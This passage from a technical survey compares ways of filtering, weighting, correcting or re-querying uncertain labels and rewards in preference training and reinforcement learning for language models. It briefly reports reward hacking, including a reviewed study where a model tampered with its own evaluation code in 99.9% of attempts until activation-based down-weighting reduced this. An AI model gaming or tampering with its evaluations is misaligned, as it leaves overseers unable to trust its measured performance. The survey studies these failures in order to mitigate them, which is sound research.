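Soft labels make sense only if the votes express opinions. The best argument for dropping some labels, made by Ghafouri and colleagues, is that people often answer questions on which they have no view. They draw on survey research since the 1960s in which people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political questions a few months apart. Adding a "don't know" option to such surveys changes the results considerably.

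They looked for the same problem in two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, when one person rated the same or a nearly identical item more than once, the scores were at least 15 points apart for 20% of items. In PluriHarms, which contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, the figure for similar prompts was 36%. One annotator scored a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version of the same request at 0.

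Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent answers were skewed in one direction. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. A soft label made from everyone's ratings would preserve this shift, which would then look like a difference of opinion. If inconsistent answers were purely random, keeping them would do limited harm, because with enough votes they would average out to 50/50, a reasonable target for a pair on which nobody has a preference.

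These figures show that the filter matters, but not that it improves the labels. People with more permissive views might also be less consistent, and the filter would then remove a real opinion along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

The case for dropping uncertain labels is weakest where the subject is disputed. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which someone had rated the same exchange inconsistently. They judged that 25 had no preference behind them, including every case with generic content, such as a greeting. They judged that most inconsistent ratings of value-laden content reflected preferences that people had constructed on the spot. For these, they recommend asking better questions and interpreting the ratings cautiously rather than excluding them. They accept that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, it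 can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference for A.

Agreement between annotators isn't enough to decide which votes to remove. Five people with settled views and five people who choose at random can both split three to two, and a filter that drops pairs with low agreement would treat both groups the same. Asking the same people again would help tell the groups apart. The table lists a similar check for each type of pair, along with the treatment best supported by the evidence so far.

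| Pair | How to recognise it | Suitable treatment | Treatment to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | A trusted judge reverses the label | Correct the label, or drop the pair if nobody can recheck it | A soft label, which records a disagreement that does not exist |
| Hard | A trusted judge confirms the label, but the model still gets it wrong | Keep it in the dataset and train on it once the model is large enough to benefit | Deleting it permanently |
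| Contested | Annotators disagree, and each makes the same choice when asked again | A soft label based on all the votes | A majority label or a tie |
| Nearly equal | Individual annotators say that either answer will do | A tie label, a 50/50 target, or ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answer | DPO with a forced winner |
| No preference | The same annotator makes different choices about trivial content | Drop the votes or give them less weight | A soft label that treats the votes as opinions |

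## Filtering and weighting reinforcement learning updates

In most reinforcement learning for language models, each response's update depends on how its score compares with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. A developer who doubts one score therefore has to consider how it affects the updates for the whole group. This differs from training on preference pairs, where dropping one pair does not directly change the updates on the others.

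### Group-relative policy optimisation

The best-known method of this kind is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to a prompt, and a reward model or verifier scores each one. If $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, a response with score $r_i$ has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}.$$

Training then raises the value of

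$$\min\big(q_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(q_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL},$$

where $q_i$ is the response's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Because of the clipping, a response stops producing an update once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction. The KL term penalises the model for drifting away from a reference model. Both limit the size of a change, but the sign of the advantage sets its direction.

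*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* gives an example of how one bad score can distort a group. A model writes four responses to a prompt that asks for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives 8 to a short, useful response and 20 to a long, repetitive one full of bold text and buzzwords, though it has little basis for judging such an odd response. Because the group mean is 9, the doubtful response gets an advantage of +1.66, while the useful one gets −0.15 and training makes it less likely.

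The table compares five ways of handling the doubtful score. The other two scores must add up to 8. Scores of 5.5 and 2.5 fit the published advantages.

| Treatment of the doubtful response | Doubtful (20) | Useful (8) | Third (5.5) | Fourth (2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the score of 20 | +1.66 | −0.15 | −0.53 | −0.98 |
| Replace the score with 0 | −1.32 | +1.32 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Mask it, but keep the old mean | 0 | −0.15 | −0.53 | −0.98 |
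| Mask it and recompute from the other three | 0 | +1.19 | +0.07 | −1.26 |
| Shrink its advantage to a tenth | +0.17 | −0.15 | −0.53 | −0.98 |

A score of zero penalizes the doubtful response more heavily than the worst of the other three. Only a score of 5.33, the average of the others, would leave its probability unchanged. Masking has the intended effect only if the developer also recomputes the mean over the remaining responses. With the old mean, all three remaining advantages are negative, so training lowers the probability of all three, and some of that probability can move to responses that nobody has judged. Shrinking the doubtful response's advantage has nearly the same flaw.

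Recomputing the mean after masking makes it less reliable in small groups, where it may average three scores instead of four. If masking leaves only one response, its advantage is zero and the group drops out of the update.

Developers already have to decide whether to train on responses that reach the length limit before giving an answer. Giving these responses a reward of zero may punish reasoning that was going well. Gupta and Joshi report that masking them helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

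### Groups that GRPO already skips

With rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO gives no update when every response in a group receives the same reward. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, show that the update on a prompt is the difference between the average gradients of the accepted and rejected responses, multiplied by

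$$\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)},$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of responses that the verifier accepts. In a group of 16, this weight is 0.50 if the verifier accepts eight responses, 0.24 if it accepts one, and zero if it accepts none. GRPO therefore skips the prompts that the model never solves, however sure the verifier is.

Heckel and colleagues tried weights that keep these prompts. One of their schemes gives every response an advantage of −1 when all of them fail. A model trained on arithmetic puzzles improved from about 2.5% correct to about 80% with this scheme and about 74% with GRPO. The choice of scheme made no notable difference for models that other developers had already trained to reason.

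Their scheme depends on the verifier rejecting only wrong answers. If the verifier rejects a whole group of correct responses because it cannot parse their format, GRPO makes no update, whereas the scheme's advantage of −1 would make all of them less likely. Skipping a group can protect a model from verifier errors, but it also removes the hardest prompts from training.

### Shrinking doubtful updates

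A developer who does not want to mask a response can give it a smaller weight. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling* proposes a method called UARM, in which the reward model predicts a conformal range for each score as well as a single value. UARM converts the width of response $i$'s range into a noise variance $N_i$ and then estimates how much of the group's variance reflects real differences in quality:

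$$S = \max(0,\; s^2 - \bar N) + \zeta.$$

Here $\bar N$ is the average noise variance in the group and $\zeta$ is a small positive constant. The new advantage is

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{S}{S + N_i}\cdot\frac{r_i - \mu}{\sqrt S}.$$

The first fraction is close to 1 for a reliable score and close to 0 for a very noisy one. But $\mu$ is still the ordinary mean of all the scores, so the method does not fix the problem in its own example. Suppose the doubtful response has a noise variance of 100 and the others have 1 each. Then $S$ is about 18.4, and the doubtful response's advantage falls from +1.66 to +0.40. The useful response's advantage goes from −0.15 to −0.22, because the mean is unchanged and the divisor $\sqrt S$ is smaller than $s$.

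If the doubtful response's noise variance rises to 200, the average noise exceeds the group's total variance and $S$ shrinks to $\zeta$. All four advantages are then close to zero, so UARM effectively skips the whole group.

The experiments measure only how well UARM predicts ratings. On the half of the test cases with the narrowest ranges, its predictions explained 54% of the variation in ratings on HelpSteer and 79% on UltraFeedback. The best rival methods explained 53% and 77%, each on the half where its own uncertainty was lowest. According to the abstract, UARM reduces reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving its answers, but the paper contains no reinforcement learning results and leaves those tests to future work.

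#### A weight that never reaches zero

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, use weights in a system that trains a language model on its own questions. The model writes a question, rates the question's quality, answers it and marks the answer. The researchers' method, COSE, multiplies the update on each answer by

$$w = \text{clip}(v\, c_V\, c_J,\; 0.1,\; 1),$$

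where $v$ is the quality rating of the question, $c_V$ is the model's confidence in that rating, and $c_J$ is its confidence in the mark. The weight never falls below 0.1, because Wei and colleagues want uncertain cases to have less influence without losing the exploration they provide.

One example asks how long it takes to fill a 240-litre tank that gains 12 litres a minute and leaks 4. The model answers 20 minutes, but the correct answer is 30. The judge gives the answer a score of 0.55 with 31% confidence, and the three factors multiply to 0.098, which COSE raises to a weight of 0.1. A correct answer to an easier question has a weight of 0.67, so the mistaken endorsement counts for about a seventh as much as the sound one. This reduction helps with an isolated mistake, but seven endorsements of the same error have about as much total effect as one sound endorsement.

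The confidence measure is also a poor guide to doubt. COSE computes it from the entropy $H$ of the judge's next-token probabilities, averaged over its output:

$$c = 1 - \frac{H}{\log |V|}.$$

$|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With 150,000 tokens, a judge that gives two verdicts equal probability has 94% confidence at that point. To average 31% confidence, a judge would have to be as uncertain at every step as if it were choosing evenly among about 3,700 tokens. A real judge would almost never have such low confidence, even if it were guessing. Under the $2p-1$ argument, a verdict that is right half the time should have no weight.

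Removing the weights lowered a 0.6-billion-parameter model's average accuracy in mathematics from 79.6% to 69.3%. But the same model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 44% to 95% under COSE, while three rival methods reached 52% to 55%. Such a large gain in such a small model raises doubts about the evaluation. Most of the gain also came from something other than the weights, since average accuracy on general reasoning rose from 46.6% to 80.7% after training without them. Wei and colleagues did not test a version that drops uncertain cases, so their results do not show that the minimum weight is better than a weight of zero.

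Gupta and Joshi describe a study that compared weighting with filtering. A model generated several answers to each question and used the most common one as the label. Weighting the votes with a verifier improved results in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, although only 25% to 39% of the answers the verifier accepted were right. Using the same verifier as a strict filter made results worse. A weak signal can therefore be useful for weighting answers even if it is too unreliable to exclude any of them.

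Weights can also target a specific kind of misbehaviour. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model had learned to tamper with the code that evaluated it in 99.9% of its attempts. Researchers reduced the advantage of responses whose internal activations resembled those associated with taking shortcuts. Tampering fell to 24.9%, and the share of problems the model solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

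### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

Some developers subtract a penalty from uncertain scores before they compute the advantages. With an ensemble of reward models, the usual formula is

$$r_{\text{penalised}} = \bar r - \gamma U,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score, $U$ is the variance of the scores and $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty. This may look like a gentle form of abstention, but it gives the model a reason to avoid whatever the reward models disagree about.

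In the four-response example, a penalty of 10 would lower the doubtful score from 20 to 10. The response would still have the highest score in the group, so training would make it more likely. A penalty of 20 would lower the score to zero and make the response less likely. Only a penalty of 14.67 would do neither, and that figure depends on the scores of the other three responses.

A penalty makes sense if unfamiliar responses could be dangerous, but it is less suitable when they are only unusual. If the reward models disagree about a correct proof because it uses a rare method, the penalty teaches the model to avoid that method, whereas masking would leave the model's tendency to use it unchanged.

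Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that penalizing each response separately is too pessimistic, because each penalty assumes that the reward model has erred in the worst direction for that response. There may be no single set of errors that is worst for every response. Their method, AdvPO, instead looks for the one plausible reward function that is worst for the model's responses as a whole, and trains the model to do well under it. The average of the responses' separate worst-case rewards can never be higher than the worst case of their average reward, so AdvPO is less pessimistic.

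Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that a single worst case for all responses does not separate reliable scores from unreliable ones. They are most concerned about advantages with the wrong sign. For each response, they calculate how far the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse the sign:

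$$\Delta_i = \frac{|A_i|}{\lVert h_i - \bar h\rVert}.$$

Here $A_i$ is the score minus the group mean, without the division by $s$. The reward model computes the score from the vector $h_i$, and $\bar h$ is the group's average vector. The SignCert-PO method multiplies the advantage by $1 - \kappa/\Delta_i$, which moves it toward zero by $\kappa$ times the distance between $h_i$ and $\bar h$. If $\Delta_i$ is smaller than $\kappa$, the advantage changes sign. The developer sets $\kappa$ so that the sign changes for a fixed share of responses, which was 40% in one experiment.

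SignCert-PO mainly corrects advantages that are close to zero. Suppose all four vectors in the example are one unit from their average and $\kappa = 2$. The method correctly changes the useful response's advantage from −1 to +1. But it lowers the doubtful response's advantage only from +11 to +9, so training still strongly encourages that response. The method would reverse this advantage only if the response's vector were more than 5.5 units from the average. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that a large error in one score can shift the mean and reverse the signs of the other advantages.

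They compared several methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. In each test, a stronger model stood in for human judges, comparing the trained model's responses with reference responses. The table shows how often the trained model won. The plain method is Dr. GRPO, which is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

| Task and model | Before | Plain | Uncertainty penalty | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
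|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

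The uncertainty penalty did worse than plain training on all four summary tests and better on both AlpacaFarm tests. On AlpacaFarm, plain training made the models worse, and the penalty prevented most or all of that damage. The ensemble used three smaller reward models to keep the total size equal, so less accurate scoring may explain part of the penalty's poor results. But larger reward models did not help the smallest model.

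SignCert-PO had a higher win rate than plain training on five of the six tests. Ono and colleagues tuned every method with the same judge that produced the final scores, and some results for the penalty and AdvPO come from a single run. The benefit was largest for the smallest model and when the reward model had little training data. With a very weak KL penalty, SignCert-PO did not prevent the model's quality from collapsing.

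### Accept, appeal or abstain

Apart from SignCert-PO's, the weights described so far are never negative, so they can shrink a wrong update but cannot correct its direction. *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the decision to update and the size of the update as separate steps.

A simulation of 1,280 updates, of which 13.9% had the wrong sign, illustrates the difference. Shrinking updates according to confidence reduced their average size from 0.142 to 0.107, but 13.9% still had the wrong sign. Net movement in the right direction also fell, from 0.103 to 0.089, because the method shrank good updates too.

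In their method, a verifier gives each proposed update a sign and a confidence score. The rule has two thresholds:

1. If the score is above the higher threshold, accept the update.
2. If the score is between the two thresholds, appeal to a second verifier, as long as the budget allows.
3. Otherwise, abstain.

After an appeal, training makes the update only if the second verifier agrees with the first and is confident enough. Otherwise, training skips the update, so an appeal can confirm a verdict but not reverse it. A separate step then sets the size of each accepted update.

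Hu and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, using the small language model Qwen3.5-0.8B. The table compares the method with six alternatives, each trained with three random seeds.

| Method | Accuracy | Selective risk | Coverage | Wrong updates, share of all proposals | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make every update | 70.5% | 9.1% | 100% | 9.1% | 1.00 |
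| Keep a random subset | 69.8% | 9.6% | 41% | 4.0% | 1.01 |
| Confidence threshold | 72.7% | 12.4% | 38% | 4.7% | 1.03 |
| Certified threshold, no appeals | 73.2% | 7.5% | 32% | 2.4% | 1.04 |
| Noise correction | 72.4% | 8.3% | 99.9% | 8.3% | 1.08 |
| Second verifier on every case | 73.5% | 6.7% | 74% | 4.9% | 1.38 |
| Accept, appeal or abstain | 74.1% | 7.0% | 41% | 2.9% | 1.16 |

The plain confidence threshold raised selective risk from 9.14% to 12.41%, so the updates it kept were wrong more often than the average update. Yet accuracy rose from 70.5% to 72.7%. The filter reduced the total number of wrong updates, but that probably doesn't explain the gain, because accuracy fell slightly with the random subset, which contained even fewer wrong updates.

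Neither measure of wrong updates explains these accuracy figures. Wrong updates can differ greatly in how much harm they do, and the correct updates that a filter discards can differ in value. Chance may also explain much of the pattern. With 1,319 test questions, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points from the choice of questions alone.

A fairer comparison matches both the number of updates and their average size, to separate the effect of better selection from that of training less. In that test, the method had a selective risk of 7.0%, versus 9.6% for random selection, with a 95% interval for the difference of 1.6 to 3.6 percentage points. Accuracy was 73.8%, versus 70.1% for random selection. The selection rule therefore seemed to find better updates.

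The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. An appendix lists the same accuracy, coverage and cost for an older version of the method and the new one, with wrong updates making up 3.7% of all proposals in the older version and 2.9% in the new one. But the main table lists the older version's accuracy as 73.3%.

### How much data the guarantee needs

Hu and colleagues describe their rule as certified, meaning that a statistical test limits its selective risk. The developer first fixes a list $G$ of candidate rules, runs each of them on $n$ records, and only then looks at trusted labels. For each record, $b$ is 1 if the rule keeps the update, and $h$ is 1 if the rule keeps it and it is wrong. With a target risk of $\rho$, the average of $h - \rho b$ is

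$$\text{coverage} \times (\text{selective risk} - \rho).$$

This is negative when selective risk is below the target. To allow for chance, the test adds a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(3|G|/\delta)}{2n}},$$

and a rule passes only if the total is zero or less. The number $\delta$ is the accepted probability that any of the bounds is wrong. The 3 is there because each rule needs three bounds: one for risk, one for coverage and one for the number of appeals. If no rule passes, the method abstains on every update.

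The reported rule has a coverage of 0.4125 and a selective risk of 0.0697, and the target is 0.08. The average is therefore

$$0.4125 \times (0.0697 - 0.08) \approx -0.0042,$$

and the margin can be at most 0.0042. With 50 candidate rules and $\delta = 0.05$, that takes about 220,000 records. Even a single candidate rule would need about 113,000.

The paper lists 512 calibration problems. If each supplies one record, the margin with 50 rules is 0.088. No rule could then pass the method's test, because the average of $h - \rho b$ cannot go below −0.08 even for a rule that keeps every update and makes no mistakes. The method should therefore have made no updates. With 16,384 records, the number of verifier calls in one ordinary training run, the margin would still be 0.016, almost four times too large.

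Hu and colleagues also report that 57 of 60 runs satisfied the certificate under several kinds of verifier error. This suggests that the rule's risk was often acceptable, but it does not show that 512 records were enough to establish this in advance.

The bound requires so many records partly because it doesn't take into account that errors are rare. By a rough calculation, a binomial bound like Geifman and El-Yaniv's would require about 20,000 records for the same 50 rules, but it assumes that decisions are independent. Here each appeal uses up part of a shared budget, so one decision can affect later ones, and Hu and colleagues chose a bound that allows for this.

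Like Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, the certificate covers only cases similar to those the developer tested. When Hu and colleagues applied the rule unchanged to another set of arithmetic problems, its selective risk was 10.7%, above the 8% target and no better than the 10.4% from making every update. Recalibrating on 200 of the new problems lowered the risk to 7.4%, but 200 records are again far too few to certify a rule at this target.

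Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because the model's responses change as it learns. Hu and colleagues require a new certificate, with new trusted labels, whenever the system collects new responses. For now, the certificate is more useful as a way of calculating how much evidence a claim needs than as a guarantee for a real training run.

### Correcting for known error rates

Noise correction keeps every update and adjusts for the verifier's average error rates. Suppose a verifier accepts a share $f$ of wrong responses and rejects a share $m$ of correct ones. If $r^*$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

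$$E[r \mid r^*] = f + (1 - f - m)\, r^*.$$

Subtracting the group mean removes the constant $f$ and leaves the correct signal multiplied by $J = 1 - f - m$. If the verifier is right with probability $p$ on both correct and wrong responses, $J$ equals $2p-1$, the same factor that applies to uncertain labels. The model learns more slowly as $J$ approaches zero, and in the wrong direction if $J$ is negative.

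Solving the equation for $r^*$ gives a corrected reward,

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r - f}{1 - f - m}.$$

Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones. An accepted response then has a corrected reward of 1.29, and a rejected one has −0.14. The corrected rewards average 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, so the errors cancel out over many cases. The correction doesn't show which verdicts were wrong, and it increases the reward for each wrong acceptance. When $J$ is 0.1, the gap between the two rewards is 10, so a few mistakes can make the updates very noisy.

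*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai et al., 2025) develops this correction for language models, and a second version that needs only the share of correct responses the verifier rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that a system can estimate that share during training by sending about 10% of the rejected responses to a small second verifier. In GRPO, the correction has to come after the division by the standard deviation, because the division would otherwise cancel it.

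When researchers made a verifier reject correct answers because of their format, the second version raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With a real verifier's errors, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The method failed in a study where the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. Those errors depended on the question, whereas the correction assumes that all correct responses have the same chance of rejection.

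Random errors give developers little reason to drop updates. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. A Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% when it trained on correct rewards. But an eight-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong. The effect also depends on how the errors are distributed. In another study, reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered them by less than 2.

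Noise correction and abstention therefore suit different problems. Correction keeps coverage at 100%, so it retains hard cases, but it works only if the average error rates describe individual cases reasonably well. Abstention instead needs a score that separates good verdicts from bad ones. Neither method has a clear target on a contested case, because the error rates and the certificate both require a trusted label. For example, if five annotators split three to two on rent control, there is no $r^*$ from which to calculate the error rates or the certificate.

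An average error rate can also be misleading for hard cases. One verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest. If it also accepted 10% of wrong answers at every level, $J$ would be 0.41 for the hardest problems and 0.89 for the easiest. Multiplying both by the same correction factor would leave the signal on the hardest problems less than half as strong as on the easiest. To fix this, a developer would need separate error rates for easy and hard problems, and therefore enough trusted labels on the hard ones to measure their error rates.

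## Asking a better supervisor instead of skipping

Asking a stronger model or a human specialist costs money, so a developer has to choose which doubtful cases to send. Active querying, usually called active learning, uses a model's own uncertainty to make that choice. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, describe the usual loop: train a model on the available labels, buy labels for the unlabelled cases that look most informative, and repeat until the money runs out. They point out that the loop normally assumes that each case has one true label and that whoever answers will supply it.

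### What an answer is worth

Suppose, as before, that a correct update improves the model by $g$, a wrong one harms it by $h$, and skipping does neither. The first supervisor is right with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. If the developer follows the second supervisor's answer, the gain from asking, before the price, is

$$V = qg - (1-q)h - \max\big(0,\; pg - (1-p)h\big).$$

Take $g = 1$, $h = 4$ and $q = 0.95$. Asking about a label that is 90% likely to be right gains 0.25, because the developer would otherwise have trained on it for an average gain of 0.5. Asking about a label at 60% or 79% gains 0.75. Below the threshold of 80%, the gain doesn't depend on $p$, because training would skip the case anyway. Among skipped cases, an appeal therefore gains most where the second supervisor is most reliable, which isn't necessarily where the first was least sure.

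Appeals therefore suit epistemic uncertainty. A mathematician can probably settle whether a long proof is sound, but a sixth opinion on rent control doesn't settle the disagreement.

Gruber and colleagues conclude that the most common rule, querying the cases with the highest entropy (the most evenly spread predictions), is unsuitable where people legitimately differ, because an even prediction may be correct there. They describe an alternative by Baumler and colleagues, who train a model to predict how much annotators will disagree and then query the cases where that prediction differs most from the classifier's own uncertainty. If annotators are expected to split evenly on rent control, a classifier that gives 95% to one answer would need more labels, but one that gives 50/50 would not.

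Another option is to query only by epistemic uncertainty. A rule called BALD does this by selecting cases on which plausible versions of a model disagree. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), a study of emotions in text, BALD's performance collapsed while entropy and random selection remained stable. Querying this way works only if the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is good.

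### A router from a reward model to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues built a system that makes appeals during reinforcement learning. Its first supervisor is their reward model for pairs of answers, which they trained on 6,766 preference pairs, starting from Llama 3.1 8B. The second supervisor is DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before giving a verdict. It is much slower, but it was right on 78.9% of the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, compared with 44.9% for the reward model. The system works like this:

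1. The model in training writes four answers to a prompt, which make six pairs.
2. For each pair, the reward model computes a raw gap $s$ and a vector $\phi$ that describes the pair. The uncertainty is
$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi},$$
where $\Sigma$ is small in directions that the training pairs covered well. For a familiar pair, $u$ is close to 1.
3. If $u$ is at or below a threshold, such as 1.3, the system uses the gap $s/u$.
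4. If $u$ is above the threshold, DeepSeek-R1 names a winner or declares a tie. A win becomes a large fixed gap, $\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$ for some small $\epsilon$, and a tie becomes a gap of zero.
5. Each answer's advantage is the average of its gaps with the other three.

Suppose an answer's gaps with the other three are +0.5, −0.2 and +0.3, so its advantage, the average gap, is +0.2. If the second pair goes to the judge and the answer loses, that gap becomes −4.6 (with $\epsilon = 0.01$) and the advantage falls to −1.27. The pair on which the reward model was most uncertain now outweighs the other two. A second verdict can therefore reverse an update here, whereas in the appeals that Hu and colleagues tested it could only confirm or cancel one.

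Xu and colleagues route by $u$ rather than by the size of the gap because they expect a judge to add little where people are divided. If the reward model's training data included many pairs on disputed policies, the rent-control pair should have a small gap and a low $u$, so it would stay with the reward model. If the data included none, the pair would go to DeepSeek-R1. A tie would then be a reasonable verdict, but Zhang and colleagues found that judges often pick a winner on disputed pairs. If DeepSeek-R1 did so, the router would turn its verdict into near-certainty.

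To test the router, Xu and colleagues compared it with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge:

| Benchmark | Share of pairs sent | Accuracy, most uncertain sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
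| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The judge spent longer on the uncertain pairs, so an equal number of calls did not take equal time. On RewardBench, judging the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds, about as long as judging a random 42.5% (541 seconds). The router's lead over random selection was 2.4 percentage points at an equal number of calls, but 1.5 points at equal time (90.6% against 89.1%).

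The router did worse than random selection on RewardBench's safety questions. With 42.5% of all pairs sent to the judge, accuracy on those questions rose from 89.4% to 90.0% under the router and to 91.6% under random selection. The difference may be due to chance, but confident mistakes by the reward model would also produce it, since the router never sends those to the judge.

Xu and colleagues then used the system to train Llama 3.1 8B on about 20,000 prompts. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are corrected for length, and the MT-Bench scores are out of ten.

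| Supervision | Share of pairs sent | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
| Reward model only | 0% | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| Router | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| Random pairs | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
| Router | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| Random pairs | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

The router beat random selection on both win rates, but only by 0.5 to 2.4 points, and its MT-Bench results were mixed. Sending a random 6.4% of pairs to a better judge seemed to make the model worse on Arena-Hard than sending none, so gaps of this size may be partly noise. Xu and colleagues did not retrain the reward model on the judge's answers, so it would stay just as uncertain about similar pairs. They suggest this retraining as a next step.

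The second supervisor can be the same model reasoning at greater length. In *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a judge model first gives a one-word verdict, then reasons at length only if the probabilities of the two possible verdicts were close. This saves computation, and CAMEL averaged 82.9% on three benchmarks, 3.2 points above the best earlier model. But a model that reconsiders its own verdict may well repeat its mistakes.

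The signal used to choose which prompts get a better evaluation also matters. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares ways to choose 25% of prompts for trusted evaluation. Choosing them by the margin between the judge's scores captured 5% of the gain from a perfect choice. Asking the judge for an interval around each score and choosing the prompts with the widest intervals captured 26%.

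### Does choosing the cases pay?

In ordinary classification, active querying often modestly reduces the number of labels needed. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for working out what went wrong when people and AI controllers operate a system together, a classifier trained on 300 labels chosen by uncertainty did as well as one trained on 400 random labels, which is a typical saving. With more labels, the two methods converged.

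For preference training, two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that choosing answer pairs carefully can make most of the data unnecessary. They had 30 language models answer each of about 60,000 prompts, then used an ensemble of reward models to pick two answers per prompt for a language model judge to compare. They retrained the ensemble as the judgements came in. They used the finished datasets to train an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

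The rules they tested use different criteria to choose pairs of answers. Suppose the ensemble predicts a gap of 0 between two answers, with a plausible range of −3 to +3. The first answer's chance of winning could then be anywhere from 5% to 95%. For another pair it predicts a gap of 4, with a range of 3 to 5, so the chance is between 95% and 99%. InfoMax picks the first pair because its range is wider. DeltaUCB, one of the two rules that Melikidze and colleagues introduce, picks the second because its highest plausible chance is larger. Their other rule, DRTS, draws random scores from the plausible ranges and pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest.

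The table shows gains over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The DPO column averages the gains on tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat.

| How the two answers are chosen | Answers judged per prompt | Gain after DPO | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Widest uncertainty (InfoMax) | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
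| Best and worst of random draws (DRTS) | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Best and worst after judging every answer | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| One large and one small Qwen model | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better DPO results than 60,000 random ones. But InfoMax, which selects the pairs with the greatest uncertainty, did worse than random selection. The best DPO result, in the last row, came from assuming that the larger Qwen model's answer is always better, which requires no judge. Most of the benefit for DPO seems to come from a clear contrast between the answers rather than from the judge. Reward models benefited less from contrast. They did poorly with the Qwen pairs and needed about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match training on the full dataset.

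Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from active selection. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on pairs of answers that each model wrote during training. Their active method first picks the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest margin between the model's own DPO scores. They used 10,000 examples per setting and several judges, from a small reward model (DeBERTa) to versions of GPT-5, and measured how often each trained model beat its starting version.

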